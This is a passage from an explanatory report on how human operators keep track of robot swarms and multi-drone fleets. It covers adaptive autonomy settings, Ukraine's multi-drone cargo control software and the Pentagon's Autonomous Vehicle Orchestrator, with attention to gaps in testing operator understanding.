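- **Set by the operator:** The operator chooses the level, but must find time to do so when already busy. An operator who sets too few limits may find that the swarm departs from what he or she intended.
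- **Set by software:** A program changes the level during the mission, as in Hussein and colleagues' adaptive loop.

The review favours the third approach, which can take work from an overloaded operator and give it back to one whose attention has drifted. Giving work back carries a risk because the operator may have just lost track of what the swarm is doing and must now make decisions about it.

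Like any adaptive loop, this one makes the swarm less predictable. Suppose the flock in the factory has two settings. At the lower one, it stops at an obstacle and waits for the operator to choose a side. At the higher one, each robot goes round whichever side is nearer. The operator knows both rules and has chosen the lower setting. While the operator is busy examining an image of a possible survivor, the software detects a high workload and switches to the higher setting. When the flock reaches the rubble, it divides, although the operator still expects it to wait.

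This operator's mental model of the rules is correct, but it is no help without knowing which rule applies. If the operator predicts correctly 90 per cent of the time when right about the setting, 30 per cent when wrong about it, and is wrong about it a quarter of the time, overall accuracy falls to

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.75$$

or 75 per cent. These numbers are invented, but an experiment could measure the real ones by asking operators both what the current setting is and what the swarm will do next.

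Designers could reduce the problem by asking the operator to approve each change, but this would add a decision at the busiest moment. They could instead have the operator agree before the mission which decisions the software may take over, then announce each change and keep the current setting visible beside the swarm. The operator might still miss an announcement. For decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as dividing the flock, it seems safer to keep the setting fixed and have the robots wait.

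### What is in use in late 2026?

*Multi-drone control* (2026), a 6 November announcement by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, describes software the country already uses to let one person manage several cargo drones. The operator marks an area on a map, and the system calculates collision-free routes for the whole group. The drones take off one after another and fly to the area without satellite navigation. One interface shows all the drones, and the operator can switch between them with a click. The operator takes manual control only in the final minutes.

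This is a centrally planned fleet rather than a swarm in the strict sense. The ministry calls it "multi-drone control", and nothing in its description suggests that the drones' movements emerge from local rules.

The operator's attention could become a bottleneck at the end of the flight if drones arrive faster than the operator can handle them. For example, if each drone needs three minutes of manual control and they arrive one minute apart, the second has to wait two minutes and the sixth has to wait ten. The announcement doesn't say how many drones an operator manages or how the system handles such a queue.

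The ministry reports that one battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month. This is a practical benefit, but it doesn't show how well operators understand what the drones are doing. For example, the announcement mentions no test of whether operators notice when a drone leaves its route or can predict which drone will need them next.

The American counterpart, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, is at an earlier stage. It is meant to let one operator direct a mixed fleet of vehicles, such as drones and boats. The Pentagon launched a competition to develop it on 13 January 2026. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), which carries a Pentagon announcement from 19 November, still describes it as a software development programme and does not report that any unit is using it.

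The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) wants operators to state in plain language what they need to achieve, along with any constraints, timing and priorities. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, the software would turn spoken, written or touch-based instructions into coordinated action by the vehicles, while a person keeps oversight.

These descriptions leave out how much the vehicles would coordinate among themselves. Software that directs a whole fleet suggests central coordination, so there is no basis yet for calling the system a swarm in the strict sense. Its operators may face the same problem as the OFFSET commanders. An operator who asks for a result in plain language still needs to know which vehicles the software has chosen, and why, to recognise a bad choice before it causes harm.

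The competition assessed whether the software helps operators "understand" autonomous systems as well as give them tasks. The Pentagon says it will publish the results when the competition ends, but has not said whether they will include tests of operators' understanding. Neither its announcement nor Ukraine's mentions such a test so far.
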